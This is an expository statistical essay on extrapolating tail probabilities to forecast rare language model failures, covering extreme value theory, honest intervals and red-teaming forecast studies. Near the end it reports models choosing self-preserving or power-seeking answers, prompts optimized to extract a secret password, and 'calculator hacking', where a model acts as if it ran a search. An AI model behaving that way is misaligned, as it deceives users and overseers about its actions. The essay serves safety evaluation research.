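A predictive probability doesn't show how wide the interval for p is, but for some purposes the width doesn't matter. The expected number of failures in N queries is exactly N times the predictive probability, however uncertain p is. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, calculating the expected harm requires no other information about p.

But the objection is right about the pattern of failures. Consider two models, each with a predictive probability of 6.8 × 10^-7. Model A's figure comes from ten exceedances and a fixed shape, while model B's rate is known almost exactly from long experience. Both developers should expect about 680 failures in a billion queries. Model B is practically certain to fail at least once, but model A has a 42% chance of no failures, because all its queries share the same unknown p, which may well be below 10^-9.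 Model A's expected count comes mostly from a small chance that it will fail many thousands of times.

Northrop and colleagues saw the same effect in wave heights. The N-year predictive return level is the value that the largest wave height in a single year exceeds with predictive probability 1/N. They compared it with the median forecast for the largest wave height in N years. The two were close for 100 years, but the return level was much higher for 1,000 and 10,000 years. For model A, the one-in-a-billion predictive return level is 40 average exceedance amounts above the threshold, while the median forecast for the maximum of a billion queries is about 17 above it. Northrop and colleagues suggest that looking directly at the distribution of the maximum may be more instructive.

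A single probability also doesn't show how much more testing could change it. Another 9,000 tests would hardly change model B's probability, but model A's would fall about 200-fold if the tests left the estimate at 10^-9 and brought the number of exceedances to a hundred. Model A's probability could also rise sharply, and its expected change is zero.

These problems arise from reducing the posterior to one number. The developer can avoid them by averaging the chance of no failures, or of more than 1,000, over the same posterior draws. This gives a forecast for the whole deployment, and the credible interval for p shows how much that forecast depends on the poorly known tail.

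## What happens when the tail model is only approximately right

Profile likelihood, the bootstrap and Bayesian analysis all treat the generalized Pareto tail as exact above the threshold, although for most distributions it is only a limit. Their intervals therefore don't account for the approximation bias caused by the gap between the true tail and this limit.

### A normal tail with no sampling error

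The normal distribution shows how large this bias can be. Its tail behaves like an exponential tail in the limit, with γ = 0. Suppose the analyst knows the distribution exactly at the threshold b = 2.326, which 1% of observations exceed, and extrapolates the tail from there. The true one-in-a-billion level is almost exactly 6.0.

The extension needs a scale and a shape. Let f be the density and define

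r(x) = P(X > x) / f(x)

Near x, raising the level by r(x) divides the exceedance probability by about 2.7, so r(b) is the local scale. In an exact generalized Pareto tail, r(x) is a straight line with slope γ, so the slope r′(b) is the local shape. Belzile and Davison explain that this local shape describes a tail above a finite threshold better than the limiting shape does, and that maximum likelihood estimates also tend to be closer to it. For the normal distribution,

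r(b) = 0.01/0.02665 = 0.375

r′(b) = b · r(b) − 1 = −0.127

A fixed-shape extension sets γ = 0. The level 6.0 is 3.67 above the threshold, or 9.79 scale units, so the extension gives a probability of 0.01 × exp(−9.79) = 5.6 × 10^-7, which is 560 times the true value.

A tail extrapolated with the local shape of −0.127 has an upper limit at 2.326 + 0.375/0.127 = 5.28, so it gives zero probability to any larger value. But a normal variable exceeds 5.28 with probability 6.6 × 10^-8, or about 160 times a day at 2.5 billion messages a day.

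| True exceedance probability | Extension with γ = 0 | Extension with γ = −0.127 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 1.3 × 10^-3 | 9.5 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 6.6 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-5 | 5.7 × 10^-5 | 2.2 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-8 |
| 10^-9 | 5.6 × 10^-7 | 0 |

Both extensions are good for the first factor of ten, and the one with the local shape is better. They fail further out because r(x) follows a curve, which for a normal tail is roughly 1/x and keeps falling without reaching zero. The fixed-shape extension holds r constant, while the local-shape extension continues it along a straight line down to zero.

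Fitting the tail model to data instead of matching it at one point changes the estimates but does not remove the problem. For this normal tail, a maximum likelihood fit with fixed shape has a scale of 0.339 and estimates the tail probability as 2 × 10^-7. A generalized Pareto tail can instead be matched to the mean and variance of the normal exceedances. It then has a shape of −0.093 and an upper limit at 6.3, and the estimate is about 2 × 10^-14.

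For a fixed-shape fit to 100 exceedances, the 95% profile interval would typically run from about 2 × 10^-8 to 1.4 × 10^-6 and would contain the true probability in only about 2% of samples. A goodness-of-fit test would usually miss the misfit. A likelihood ratio test at the 5% level would reject the exponential tail in roughly one sample in seven, and an 80% chance of rejection would require about 1,000 exceedances. A free-shape interval from the same 100 exceedances would usually contain the true probability, but only because it is so wide.

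Raising the threshold reduces the error slowly. If only 0.1% of observations exceed it, the fixed-shape extension gives 5.6 × 10^-8, which is still 56 times too high, and the local-shape extension gives 2.3 × 10^-12, which is about 430 times too low. A sample of 10,000 would then have only ten exceedances. The threshold would have to be about ten standard deviations above the mean to bring the local shape within 0.01 of its limit, and fewer than one observation in 10^23 would exceed it.

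Such errors have occurred in practice. Belzile and Davison mention an earlier model fitted to annual rainfall maxima in Venezuela up to 1998, which implied that a storm like that of December 1999 should occur about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. Sampling error probably contributed to the extreme result too, but a return period of 18 million years estimated from a few decades of data depends almost entirely on the assumed tail.

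### How fast the approximation improves

Theorems about coverage need some control over this bias, and they usually get it from a second-order condition. The first-order condition says only that the tail approaches the generalized Pareto form. The second-order condition also says how fast. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, show that for smooth distributions it concerns the gap between the local shape and the limiting shape. If a share s of observations pass the threshold, then, up to slowly changing factors,

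local shape − limiting shape ≈ C · s^ρ

Some papers give ρ a minus sign. A large ρ means the tail approaches its limiting form quickly. For exact exponential and Pareto tails the gap is zero, which corresponds to an infinite ρ. For Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, ρ is 2/ν. For the normal distribution ρ is zero, because the gap shrinks more slowly than any power of s. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) gives the corresponding rates for the maximum of n normal observations. The error of the extreme value approximation falls like 1/ln n with the limiting shape and like 1/(ln n)² with the local shape.

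An interval has the right coverage only if the bias is small compared with the standard error. For the Hill estimator, the bias is about C · s^ρ/(1 + ρ) and the standard error is γ/√k, so √k · s^ρ must tend to zero. If the analyst always keeps the top 1%, more data can make the interval worse, because it shrinks around the wrong value while the bias stays the same. The share s above the threshold therefore has to fall as the sample grows.

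The condition also determines how far an extrapolation can reach. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) considers a tail with γ ≥ 0 and no upper limit, extended with its true shape and scale. If ρ is positive, the relative error in the exceedance probability vanishes as the threshold rises, no matter how far beyond it the target lies. If ρ is zero, the paper's condition lets the extrapolation factor d grow only about as fast as a power of the auxiliary error term, which for a normal tail means a power of the threshold. This limit offers little reassurance in the standard case, where d = 10^7 is about the nineteenth power of the threshold, 2.33.

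The coverage proofs of Carl and colleagues also rely on a second-order condition or a close substitute. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) reports finite-sample simulations in which bias causes standard intervals for the shape to undercover substantially when ρ is below 1 or the analyst includes more exceedances. A corrected interval that simply assumes ρ = 1 mostly keeps its coverage.

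The analyst could try to subtract the bias, but that requires estimating C and ρ from the data, and these describe small departures from a limit that is itself hard to estimate. Belzile and Davison, who review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold, find these second-order quantities extremely difficult to estimate and doubt that data analysis can make use of them.

### Two tails that a sample can barely distinguish

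Novak (2014), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*, proves limits on accuracy that apply to every method, so the difficulty does not come from a poor choice of estimator. The proof compares a pure power law with a copy that bends slightly at a high level.

Novak's construction gives an example with two distributions and a sample of 10,000. Under the first distribution, P(X > x) = 1/x for all x above 1. Under the second, P(X > x) is the same up to x = 100, which 1% of observations exceed, and then falls in proportion to x^-1.1. At x = 10^9, the exceedance probability is 10^-9 under the first and 2 × 10^-10 under the second.

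Fitting a power law to all 10,000 observations gives a standard error of about 0.01 for the exponent. But the estimate will be close to 1.00 under both distributions, so under the second one the interval will lie well below the true tail exponent of 1.1. Fitting only the observations above 100 removes the bias but raises the standard error to about 0.1, as large as the difference between the exponents. By Novak's bound, any estimator will be wrong by at least 0.05 for one of the two distributions with a probability of at least 19%.

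For a class of heavy tails with a given ρ, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−ρ/(2ρ+1)). The example has ρ = 1/2, so the rate is n^(−1/4), and reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many observations. If the power law were exact, it would take 100 times as many. Novak also proves a bound of this kind for return levels that many observations in the sample exceed, so the problem begins well before the one-in-a-billion level.

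### Why an honest interval cannot be short

A confidence interval is honest, or uniformly valid, if it has at least its stated coverage for every distribution in a class. This matters because the analyst doesn't know which distribution produced the data. Ordinary coverage theorems hold for one fixed distribution as the sample grows, so the sample size needed for acceptable coverage can depend on the unknown tail.

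Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, prove that an honest interval cannot also be as short as the usual one. They consider heavy tails whose quantiles have the form

x(s) = s^(−γ) exp( ∫ (t = s to 1) η(t)/t dt )

Here x(s) is the level that a share s of observations exceed. The tail is an exact power law if η is zero, but η may be any function that stays within a bound A · t^ρ. The class is nonparametric because the bound limits the size of the departure from a power law, not its form. Sasaki and Wang let the class shrink towards an exact power law as the sample grows, so that the bias remains comparable to the sampling error.

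Let ω be the worst-case bias, meaning the largest shift in the Hill estimate that any departure in the class can cause. The theorem says that if an interval for γ covers the truth with probability at least 1 − β throughout the class, then in large samples

expected length ≥ (1 − β − C) · ω

where C is a constant that leaves the factor in front of ω positive. The expected length is for data from an exact power law, the most favorable case. The data cannot establish that the tail really is this simple, so the interval must still be wide enough for the bent tails that would produce almost the same sample. An analyst therefore can't begin with a wide interval and safely shorten it because the fit looks good.

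The theorem leaves open the option of adding the worst-case bias to the interval. Sasaki and Wang's honest interval for the shape is

γ̂ ± (1.96 γ̂ + B)/√k, with B = A/(1 + ρ)

and their interval for a return level is

x̂ × [1 ± (ln d)(1.96 γ̂ + B)/√k]

Bias in the shape is multiplied by ln d, just as sampling error is.

The user must supply A and ρ, which describe how far the tail might be from a power law. The theorem implies that every method needs some such input. Estimating A and ρ from the data requires further assumptions and gives up uniform validity. As a rule of thumb, Sasaki and Wang take ρ = 2γ̂, the value for Student's t, and choose A so that the bias is at most 10% of the shape.

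They tested the intervals on 5,000 simulated samples for each setting, with a data-driven choice of k. The results for γ include exact power laws and the largest departure they tried:

| True shape and tail | Ordinary interval, n = 250 | Ordinary interval, n = 1,000 | Honest interval, n = 250 | Honest interval, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, exact power law | 92% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| γ = 1, largest departure | 77% | 65% | 98% | 99% |
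| γ = 0.5, exact power law | 91% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| γ = 0.5, largest departure | 51% | 61% | 87% | 93% |

The ordinary interval often became less reliable as the sample grew. The honest intervals were about twice as long, but their coverage still fell short of 95% in the last row, where the true bias was probably larger than the rule of thumb allows. Taking the overlap of honest intervals from several thresholds gave coverage between 92% and 95% there.

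For return levels, the ordinary interval contained the true value in 78% to 93% of samples, and the honest interval did in 95% to 99%. Both were tested only on the level that 1% of observations exceed, which lies inside the data, so these results provide little evidence about long extrapolations.

A wider interval can still be useful. Sasaki and Wang used United States records for 2002 to estimate the birth weight below which 1% of babies fall. The interval widened from 1.46–1.56 kg to 1.30–1.72 kg for their benchmark group of mothers, and from 0–0.63 kg to 0–1.08 kg for otherwise similar mothers with no prenatal visits, but the two groups remained clearly separated.

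The same allowance widens the interval more in the standard case. For a tail close to a power law and 100 exceedances, allowing for a 10% bias in the shape parameter widens the interval for the exceedance probability from a factor of 24 each way to a factor of about 120. This additional factor of five would remain however many exceedances the developer collected under the same rule of thumb.

### Intervals that adapt to the tail

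An analyst who doesn't know ρ would like an interval that is short when the tail is nearly a power law and longer when it isn't. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, show when this is possible for heavy tails.

A regular class of distributions, with a large ρ, lies inside an irregular class with a small ρ. Some irregular distributions are so close to the regular class that no test can detect the difference, and an interval short enough for the regular class will fail for them. Carpentier and Kim therefore exclude these distributions. The excluded zone must be at least about n^(−ρ/(2ρ+1)) wide, where ρ is that of the irregular class, and they construct an adaptive interval that works when the zone is wider than this by only a logarithmic factor.

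The interval comes from a series of tests that check, for each candidate ρ, whether the observed exceedance frequencies depart too far from the best-fitting power law. Under these assumptions, the error in the estimate of ρ shrinks only at the rate 1/ln n, but that is accurate enough to set the interval's width. The user must still choose a constant that limits the size of the departure. Carpentier and Kim admit that there is no simple way to choose it and offer a heuristic.

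The adaptive method does best on rounded data, such as wages or river levels recorded in whole units. Rounding turns a smooth tail into a step function, which violates the usual second-order conditions. For a rounded power law with γ = 0.5 and 10,000 observations, the adaptive 95% interval covered the true γ in 99 of 100 simulated samples. A standard interval with an estimated optimal threshold covered it in 16 of 100, and in only 7 of 100 with 100,000 observations. At 10,000 observations, the adaptive interval was about five times as long as the standard one.

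It was less reliable with 1,000 observations from a Cauchy distribution, covering the true shape in only 52 of 100 samples. The theory guarantees coverage for sufficiently large samples, but an analyst can't tell from the data whether a sample is large enough.

### Assuming less about the tail

Some statisticians drop the parametric tail and look for the worst case under a weaker assumption. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) assumes only that the density is convex beyond the threshold, meaning that it falls less and less steeply. All the common parametric tails have this property.

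In the normal example, assuming a convex density rules out very little. If an analyst knows the exact density and slope at 2.326, and that 1% of the probability lies beyond that point, then the density must stay above its tangent line, and the area under that line is 0.57%. The remaining 0.43% could be spread thinly over any distance, so the upper bound on the probability of exceeding 6.0 is about 0.0043. This is over four million times the true value and less than a factor of three below the original 1%.

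A less drastic approach considers every distribution within a certain distance of the fitted model. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) takes this approach because the assumptions behind extrapolation are difficult or impossible to verify. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) describes a result that, when distance is measured by Rényi divergence, the worst-case tail still has an extreme value form but with a different shape parameter. The choice of neighborhood can strongly influence the answer, so the user again has to supply the most important quantity. A neighborhood around a smooth fitted tail may also be too small to include the true distribution if a rare, hidden group of inputs produces the highest scores.

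### Extrapolating in the logarithm of the probability

De Valk's alternative model, for target probabilities that shrink like n^-τ with τ > 1, expresses rarity as y = ln(1/p). In the standard case, the threshold is at y = 4.6 and the target is at y = 20.7.

The generalized Pareto limit applies when an event becomes rarer by a fixed factor, which adds a fixed amount to y. A target of n^-τ instead multiplies y by a roughly fixed factor λ, here 20.7/4.6 = 4.5. The distance to the target therefore grows with n, and the limit no longer guarantees a good approximation at the target.

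For a normal distribution, the level exceeded with probability e^-y is roughly √(2y). A fixed-shape extension from y to λy follows the tangent and reaches √(2y) · (1 + (λ − 1)/2), whereas the true level is √(2y) · √λ. Dividing the overshoot by the true distance from the threshold gives

relative error = (√λ − 1)/2

With λ = 4.5, the extension overshoots by approximately 56% of the distance from the threshold to the true level, regardless of sample size. The exact figure at the 1% threshold is 65%, because the extension puts the one-in-a-billion level at 8.4 instead of 6.0.

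de Valk proves a general version of this result. When γ = 0, the relative error vanishes only if the level eventually behaves like a straight line in y, as it does for an exponential tail. Normal and lognormal tails both fail this test. When γ is positive, the generalized Pareto approximation remains adequate by a weaker standard, which compares the logarithms of the levels.

The alternative is the log-generalized-Weibull model, or log-GW. It assumes that the logarithm of the level changes regularly when y is multiplied by a factor:

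ln x ≈ ln b + g · (λ^θ − 1)/θ, with λ = ln(1/p)/ln(n/k)

The scale g and the shape θ have the same roles as a and γ in the generalized Pareto model. Power-law tails have θ = 1, the lognormal has θ = 1/2, and the normal has θ = 0, where the last factor becomes ln λ. The model therefore distinguishes many tails that the generalized Pareto limit treats as one exponential-like case. It does not cover tails with a negative limiting γ.

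When θ = 0, the formula simplifies to x = b · λ^g. *Comparison of Weibull tail-coefficient estimators* (Gardes and Girard, 2011) studies estimators for this case, which includes the normal and gamma distributions. Convergence can be slow here too. For a normal tail, g is 1/2 in the limit but 0.74 at the 1% threshold. The one-in-a-billion level comes out at 4.9 with the first value and 7.1 with the second.

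Matching θ to the local curvature works better. At the normal distribution's 1% point, this gives θ = −0.33 and a probability of about 4 × 10^-11 of exceeding 6.0. The generalized Weibull model, which applies the same formula to the level instead of its logarithm, gives about 7 × 10^-10. Both use the same local information as the generalized Pareto extension, which gave a probability of zero.

De Valk proves that ln p̃/ln p tends to 1, where p̃ is the true probability of exceeding the estimated level. This is a weaker guarantee than a small relative error in p. For a target of 10^-9, a 10% error in the logarithm allows anything from 10^-9.9 to 10^-8.1, or between 0.3 and 20 failures a day at 2.5 billion messages. The log-GW figure of 4 × 10^-11 is off by 16% in the logarithm and by a factor of 27 in the probability. For p̃/p itself to tend to 1, the approach to the limit must be faster, a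 condition de Valk calls rather restrictive for the paper's estimator.

de Valk also compared the two models in simulations, with samples of 32 to 65,536 observations and a target probability of n^-2. At the largest size this is 2.3 × 10^-10, which is rarer than the target in the standard case. For lognormal data, the generalized Pareto estimates settled at a fixed distance above the true level, while the bias of the log-GW estimates vanished quickly. For normal data, the generalized Pareto estimates were too low and the log-GW estimates were much better, although some bias remained. On two heavy-tailed distributions the models performed similarly.

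These comparisons used the best threshold for each method, which an analyst could find only by knowing the true distribution. De Valk considers it premature to draw conclusions from so few examples. The paper provides no confidence intervals for the biased estimates, and sampling error would make such intervals wide. In the normal example, an error of 0.1 in the local shape, typical with 100 exceedances, moves the generalized Weibull estimate from 7 × 10^-10 to about 2 × 10^-7 or 2 × 10^-19, depending on the error's sign.

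## Intervals for forecasts of rare language model behaviors

Jones and colleagues forecast rare language model behaviors by fitting a fixed-shape tail to the ten highest scores in a test set. Their method gives a single number for each forecast, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. The interval therefore has to come from the theory of tail fits.

### A straight line through ten scores

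The method starts from the elicitation probability p of each test query. If the behavior is one specific answer, a developer can calculate p exactly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment. For a broader behavior, such as giving any useful instructions for making a poison, the developer has to sample many outputs and count those that show the behavior.

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude but cannot exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert them to an elicitation score:

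ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A query with p = 10^-8 scores −2.9, one with p = 0.01 scores −1.5, and one with p = 0.5 scores 0.4. The score has no upper limit, and every score converts back to a probability below 1.

The forecast assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = −ψ/β + constant

This is an exponential tail, with γ = 0 and scale β, so the score that one query in n exceeds rises by β each time n grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The corresponding −ln p shrinks in proportion to n^(−β).

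The analyst ranks the m test scores and plots each of the top ten against the logarithm of its estimated share. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from a plot in the original paper that the i-th highest score gets the share i/(m + 1). With 1,000 queries, the ten points cover shares from about 1% down to 0.1%. The analyst then fits the line by ordinary least squares and extends it to a share of 1/n to get the forecast for n queries.

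Extreme value theory also allows a heavy tail or an upper limit. Jones and colleagues choose γ = 0 partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that searching through more queries is also a kind of optimization, so the best score might improve in the same way. They offer this as intuition and leave testing the other two tail types to later work.

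The line yields three forecasts. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries, and the method forecasts it with a return level. The behavior frequency is an exceedance probability, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set value such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n queries once.

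### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all trying to extract information about it. Jones and colleagues split these into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets, and forecast the worst-query risk for four Claude models from 2024 or earlier. The mean absolute error, in orders of magnitude, was:

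| Evaluation queries | 10,000 deployment queries | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

An error of 1.3 is a factor of 20, and an error of 2.15 is a factor of 140. More evaluation queries clearly helped. The table is less informative about the effect of extrapolation distance, because at 50,000 deployment queries and above, each set of 100,000 provides only one split.

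Across all sizes, the mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. In a separate test that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

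The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time. The method's excess of overestimates is a result of how it fits the tail, and may not carry over to other tails.

Individual forecasts of behavior frequency missed by 0.80 orders of magnitude on average. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the error fell to 0.38. This suggests that roughly half of the error came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set, and a confidence interval could capture that half. The rest remained after averaging, so it was probably due to the shape of the tail or the bias of the method.

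A second set of tests examined whether system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) led the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Errors in the worst-query risk were much smaller than in the first set, with a mean of 0.06 orders of magnitude for individual questions. Many of the probabilities were already large, which leaves little room for error on a logarithmic scale. The error was 0.19 when no system prompt in the evaluation set had reached a probability of 0.5. Forecasts of behavior frequency were slightly worse than in the first set, with a mean error of 1.05.

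### Why the line tends to run high

While comparing ways to generate attacks, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts were slightly too high and that the excess grew as they extrapolated further. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this happens even if the tail is exactly exponential.

One cause is the plotting position, which assigns the top score of m the share 1/(m + 1). The logarithm of its true share is on average lower than log(1/(m + 1)), so the highest points sit too close together on the horizontal axis and the score appears to rise too quickly. The other cause is the direction of the regression. The method regresses the log share on the score and then solves for the score. Unless the points lie exactly on a line, this gives a faster rise than regressing the score on the log share.

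With ten points and a large evaluation set, the average excess over the highest deployment score is

β × (0.32 ln R + 0.06)

where R is the number of deployment queries divided by the number of evaluation queries. For R = 100 this is 1.5β. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion makes R a million and the excess 4.5β. At that distance the average forecast for a billion queries equals the expected maximum of about 86 billion.

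Schwarzer and Niekum derive two corrections that remove this bias but not the random error. For 44 evaluation and 891 deployment queries, the uncorrected forecast has a mean squared error of 10.4β² on an exponential tail. The better correction lowers it to 7.1β². No forecast from the same ten scores that shifts and rescales with them can go below 5.1β², so even over this short extrapolation, a better formula of this kind can remove only about half of the squared error.

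### An interval for one forecast

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries, that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10^-8, and that the fitted score rises by β = 0.1 for each factor of e in the number of queries. The score at the 1% point is −2.91. The one-in-a-billion query is 16.1 factors of e further out, so its forecast score is −2.91 + 1.61 = −1.30. This corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.025, or about once in 40 attempts, even though no query in the developer's tests had a probability above one in a million.

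The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the slope. Gabaix and Ibragimov showed in 2011 that the slope of a rank regression has a relative standard error of about √(2/k) in large samples. Regression software reports a much smaller figure because it treats the ranked points as independent, although neighboring points are correlated. Maximum likelihood has a relative standard error of 1/√k, so least squares needs twice as many exceedances for the same precision.

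With k = 10, √(2/k) is 0.45, and the 95% interval for β runs from 0.012 to 0.188. Converting both ends to scores and then to probabilities gives the first row below. The other rows keep the same estimate and change the fit:

| Fit | Scores used | 95% interval for the one-in-a-billion query |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fixed shape | 10 | 3 × 10^-7 to 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood, fixed shape, profile interval | 10 | 6 × 10^-4 to 0.5 |
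| Maximum likelihood, fixed shape | 100 | 0.006 to 0.07 |
| Maximum likelihood, free shape | 100 | 4 × 10^-21 to 0.75 |
| Maximum likelihood, free shape, profile interval | 100 | about 10^-4 to almost 1 |

The first interval covers six orders of magnitude. At its lower end, even the worst of a billion queries would need millions of attempts to produce the behavior, while at its upper end it would succeed in almost half of attempts. Ten times as many tests and a maximum likelihood fit narrow the range to about a factor of ten, provided the tail of the scores is exponential.

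Every row that does not use a profile interval relies on a large-sample formula. With a free shape, the formula again gives a lower limit far below 10^-8, which is impossible because 1% of queries exceed that value. The profile interval avoids this but still rules out very little. For ten scores, a relative error of 0.45 is also too large for the approximation to be accurate, and the average excess described above is a further problem. If the true tail had exactly this example's figures, the average score forecast by the least-squares method would correspond to a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.025.

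The example may be too pessimistic. With β = 0.1, sampling error alone would put only about 60% of forecasts for 90,000 queries within a factor of ten, compared with 86% in the test by Jones and colleagues. Keeping the same top-1% value and lowering β to about 0.035 roughly reproduces their success rate. The forecast for a billion queries then falls to 3 × 10^-5, with an interval from 3 × 10^-8 to 0.002, which still spans almost five orders of magnitude. Forecasts can therefore do well at 90,000 queries and still have a very wide interval at a billion.

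Jones and colleagues write that a test at the scale of billions "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". In their longest test from 1,000 queries, d is 900 and ln d is 6.8. For a billion queries, ln d is 16.1, which makes the standard error of the score 2.4 times as large with a fixed shape and about 5.6 times as large with a free shape near γ = 0. The remark is therefore defensible only if one is already confident that the line stays straight. The tests of worst-query risk stop at 90,000 queries, so they provide no evidence about the remaining four orders of magnitude.

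### Noise in the scores and in the maximum

The example assumes that the developer knows each test query's elicitation probability exactly. Jones and colleagues knew it in most of their tests, where the target was a specific answer or keyword. In the more realistic tests, where any output containing the keyword counted, they estimated it by sampling 100 outputs per query, or 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behavior.

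With 100 outputs, the smallest estimate above zero is 1%. A query with p = 10^-8 would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, so its estimated score would be minus infinity. The example could not use this kind of measurement, because seeing ten bad outputs from one such query would take about a billion samples.

Larger probabilities are measurable but noisy. A binomial count from s outputs gives the score a standard error of about

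√((1 − p)/(ps)) / (−ln p)

For p = 0.01, this is 0.22 with 100 outputs and 0.10 with 500. When β is 0.1, the top ten true scores typically span only about 0.28, so the noise can be almost as large as the differences the line is meant to fit.

This noise also biases the forecast, because the highest estimates tend to belong to queries that have a high p and were also overestimated by chance. If 1,000 queries all have p = 0.01 and each is sampled 100 times, the top ten estimates would typically be about three at 0.05 and seven at 0.04. A line through these points rises by 0.055 per factor of e, and its forecast for the one-in-a-billion query is 0.26, while the true value is 0.01.

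The published tests would not have exposed this problem, because Jones and colleagues estimated the deployment probabilities by the same repeated sampling. The maximum they were forecasting therefore contained the same kind of noise. Their mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude is good evidence that the method can forecast measured maxima up to 10,000 queries, but weaker evidence that it can forecast the true maxima.

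Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate each query's risk more efficiently, then use extreme value theory to forecast the probability that the riskiest of n unseen queries exceeds a chosen risk level. Their data are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, split randomly into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and nearly every request has paraphrases in both, so the experiment does not test long extrapolations or unfamiliar requests.

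The deployment maximum would still be random even if the scores were perfect and the tail were known exactly. In the example, the middle 95% of outcomes for the worst of a billion queries would run from 0.015 to 0.08. In units of β, this randomness has a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 7.2 for the slope error in the ten-point fit. Adding the variances widens the ten-point range by less than 2%. With 100 exceedances and maximum likelihood, the slope error has a standard deviation of only 1.6, and the same randomness widens the range by 28%.

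### Queries that the evaluation set lacks

All these intervals assume that the highest deployment scores lie on the same curve as the highest evaluation scores. Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts that make this assumption explicit:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank error + curvature error − occupancy error

The rank error is the noise and bias from fitting a line to a few ranked scores. The curvature error arises if the tail bends, and is positive when the tail is lighter than exponential and negative when it is heavier. The occupancy error arises when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

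They demonstrate the last problem with a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Each set of 935 prompts includes three that an optimization program has tuned to extract the password. A random evaluation set of 44 of these prompts misses all three about 87% of the time. A line fitted to the evaluation set's top scores then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the line's confidence interval measures only the uncertainty about those prompts.

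The same thing can happen on a larger scale with any rare type of query. If one user message in ten million uses a particularly effective attack, there is a 99.9% chance that a test set of 10,000 messages will contain no examples of it, while a billion messages will contain about a hundred.

Forecasts did worse on natural data than on the generated queries. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the typical error was 1.5 orders of magnitude, even though there were only about eight times as many deployment prompts as evaluation prompts. Real prompts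 probably mix more kinds of request than the queries Jones and colleagues generated from a single instruction per substance, which would explain why the errors changed direction.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a set of training prompts into evaluation and deployment parts, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. On new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Straightening the tail still leaves some forecast error. For the best perfectly straight tails they could construct within that version's limits, about 90% of the remaining squared error came from variation between random splits, which shrinks when the line is fitted to more scores. The training also needs examples of the dangerous prompts, so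 it cannot straighten the tail for an attack that nobody has collected yet.

### Counting failures in a simulated deployment

OpenAI estimates these rates without extrapolating from scores. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an existing model, remove that model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each type of misbehavior. Because the conversations are a random sample of recent use, the share of bad replies is a direct estimate of the rate after release.

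OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied 20 types of misbehavior across several GPT-5 releases and about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production data. The median error over all releases was a factor of 1.5. This is far smaller than the error of the typical worst-query forecast, but the two are not comparable, because these behaviors were common enough to count. The production rates for GPT-5.4 were mostly between a few and about a hundred per 100,000 replies.

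Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues show uncertainty as error bars of one binomial standard error. These bars measure only sampling error, and the largest miss shows how much they can leave out. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, that rate corresponds to nearly 250 cases and a standard error of only 6%.

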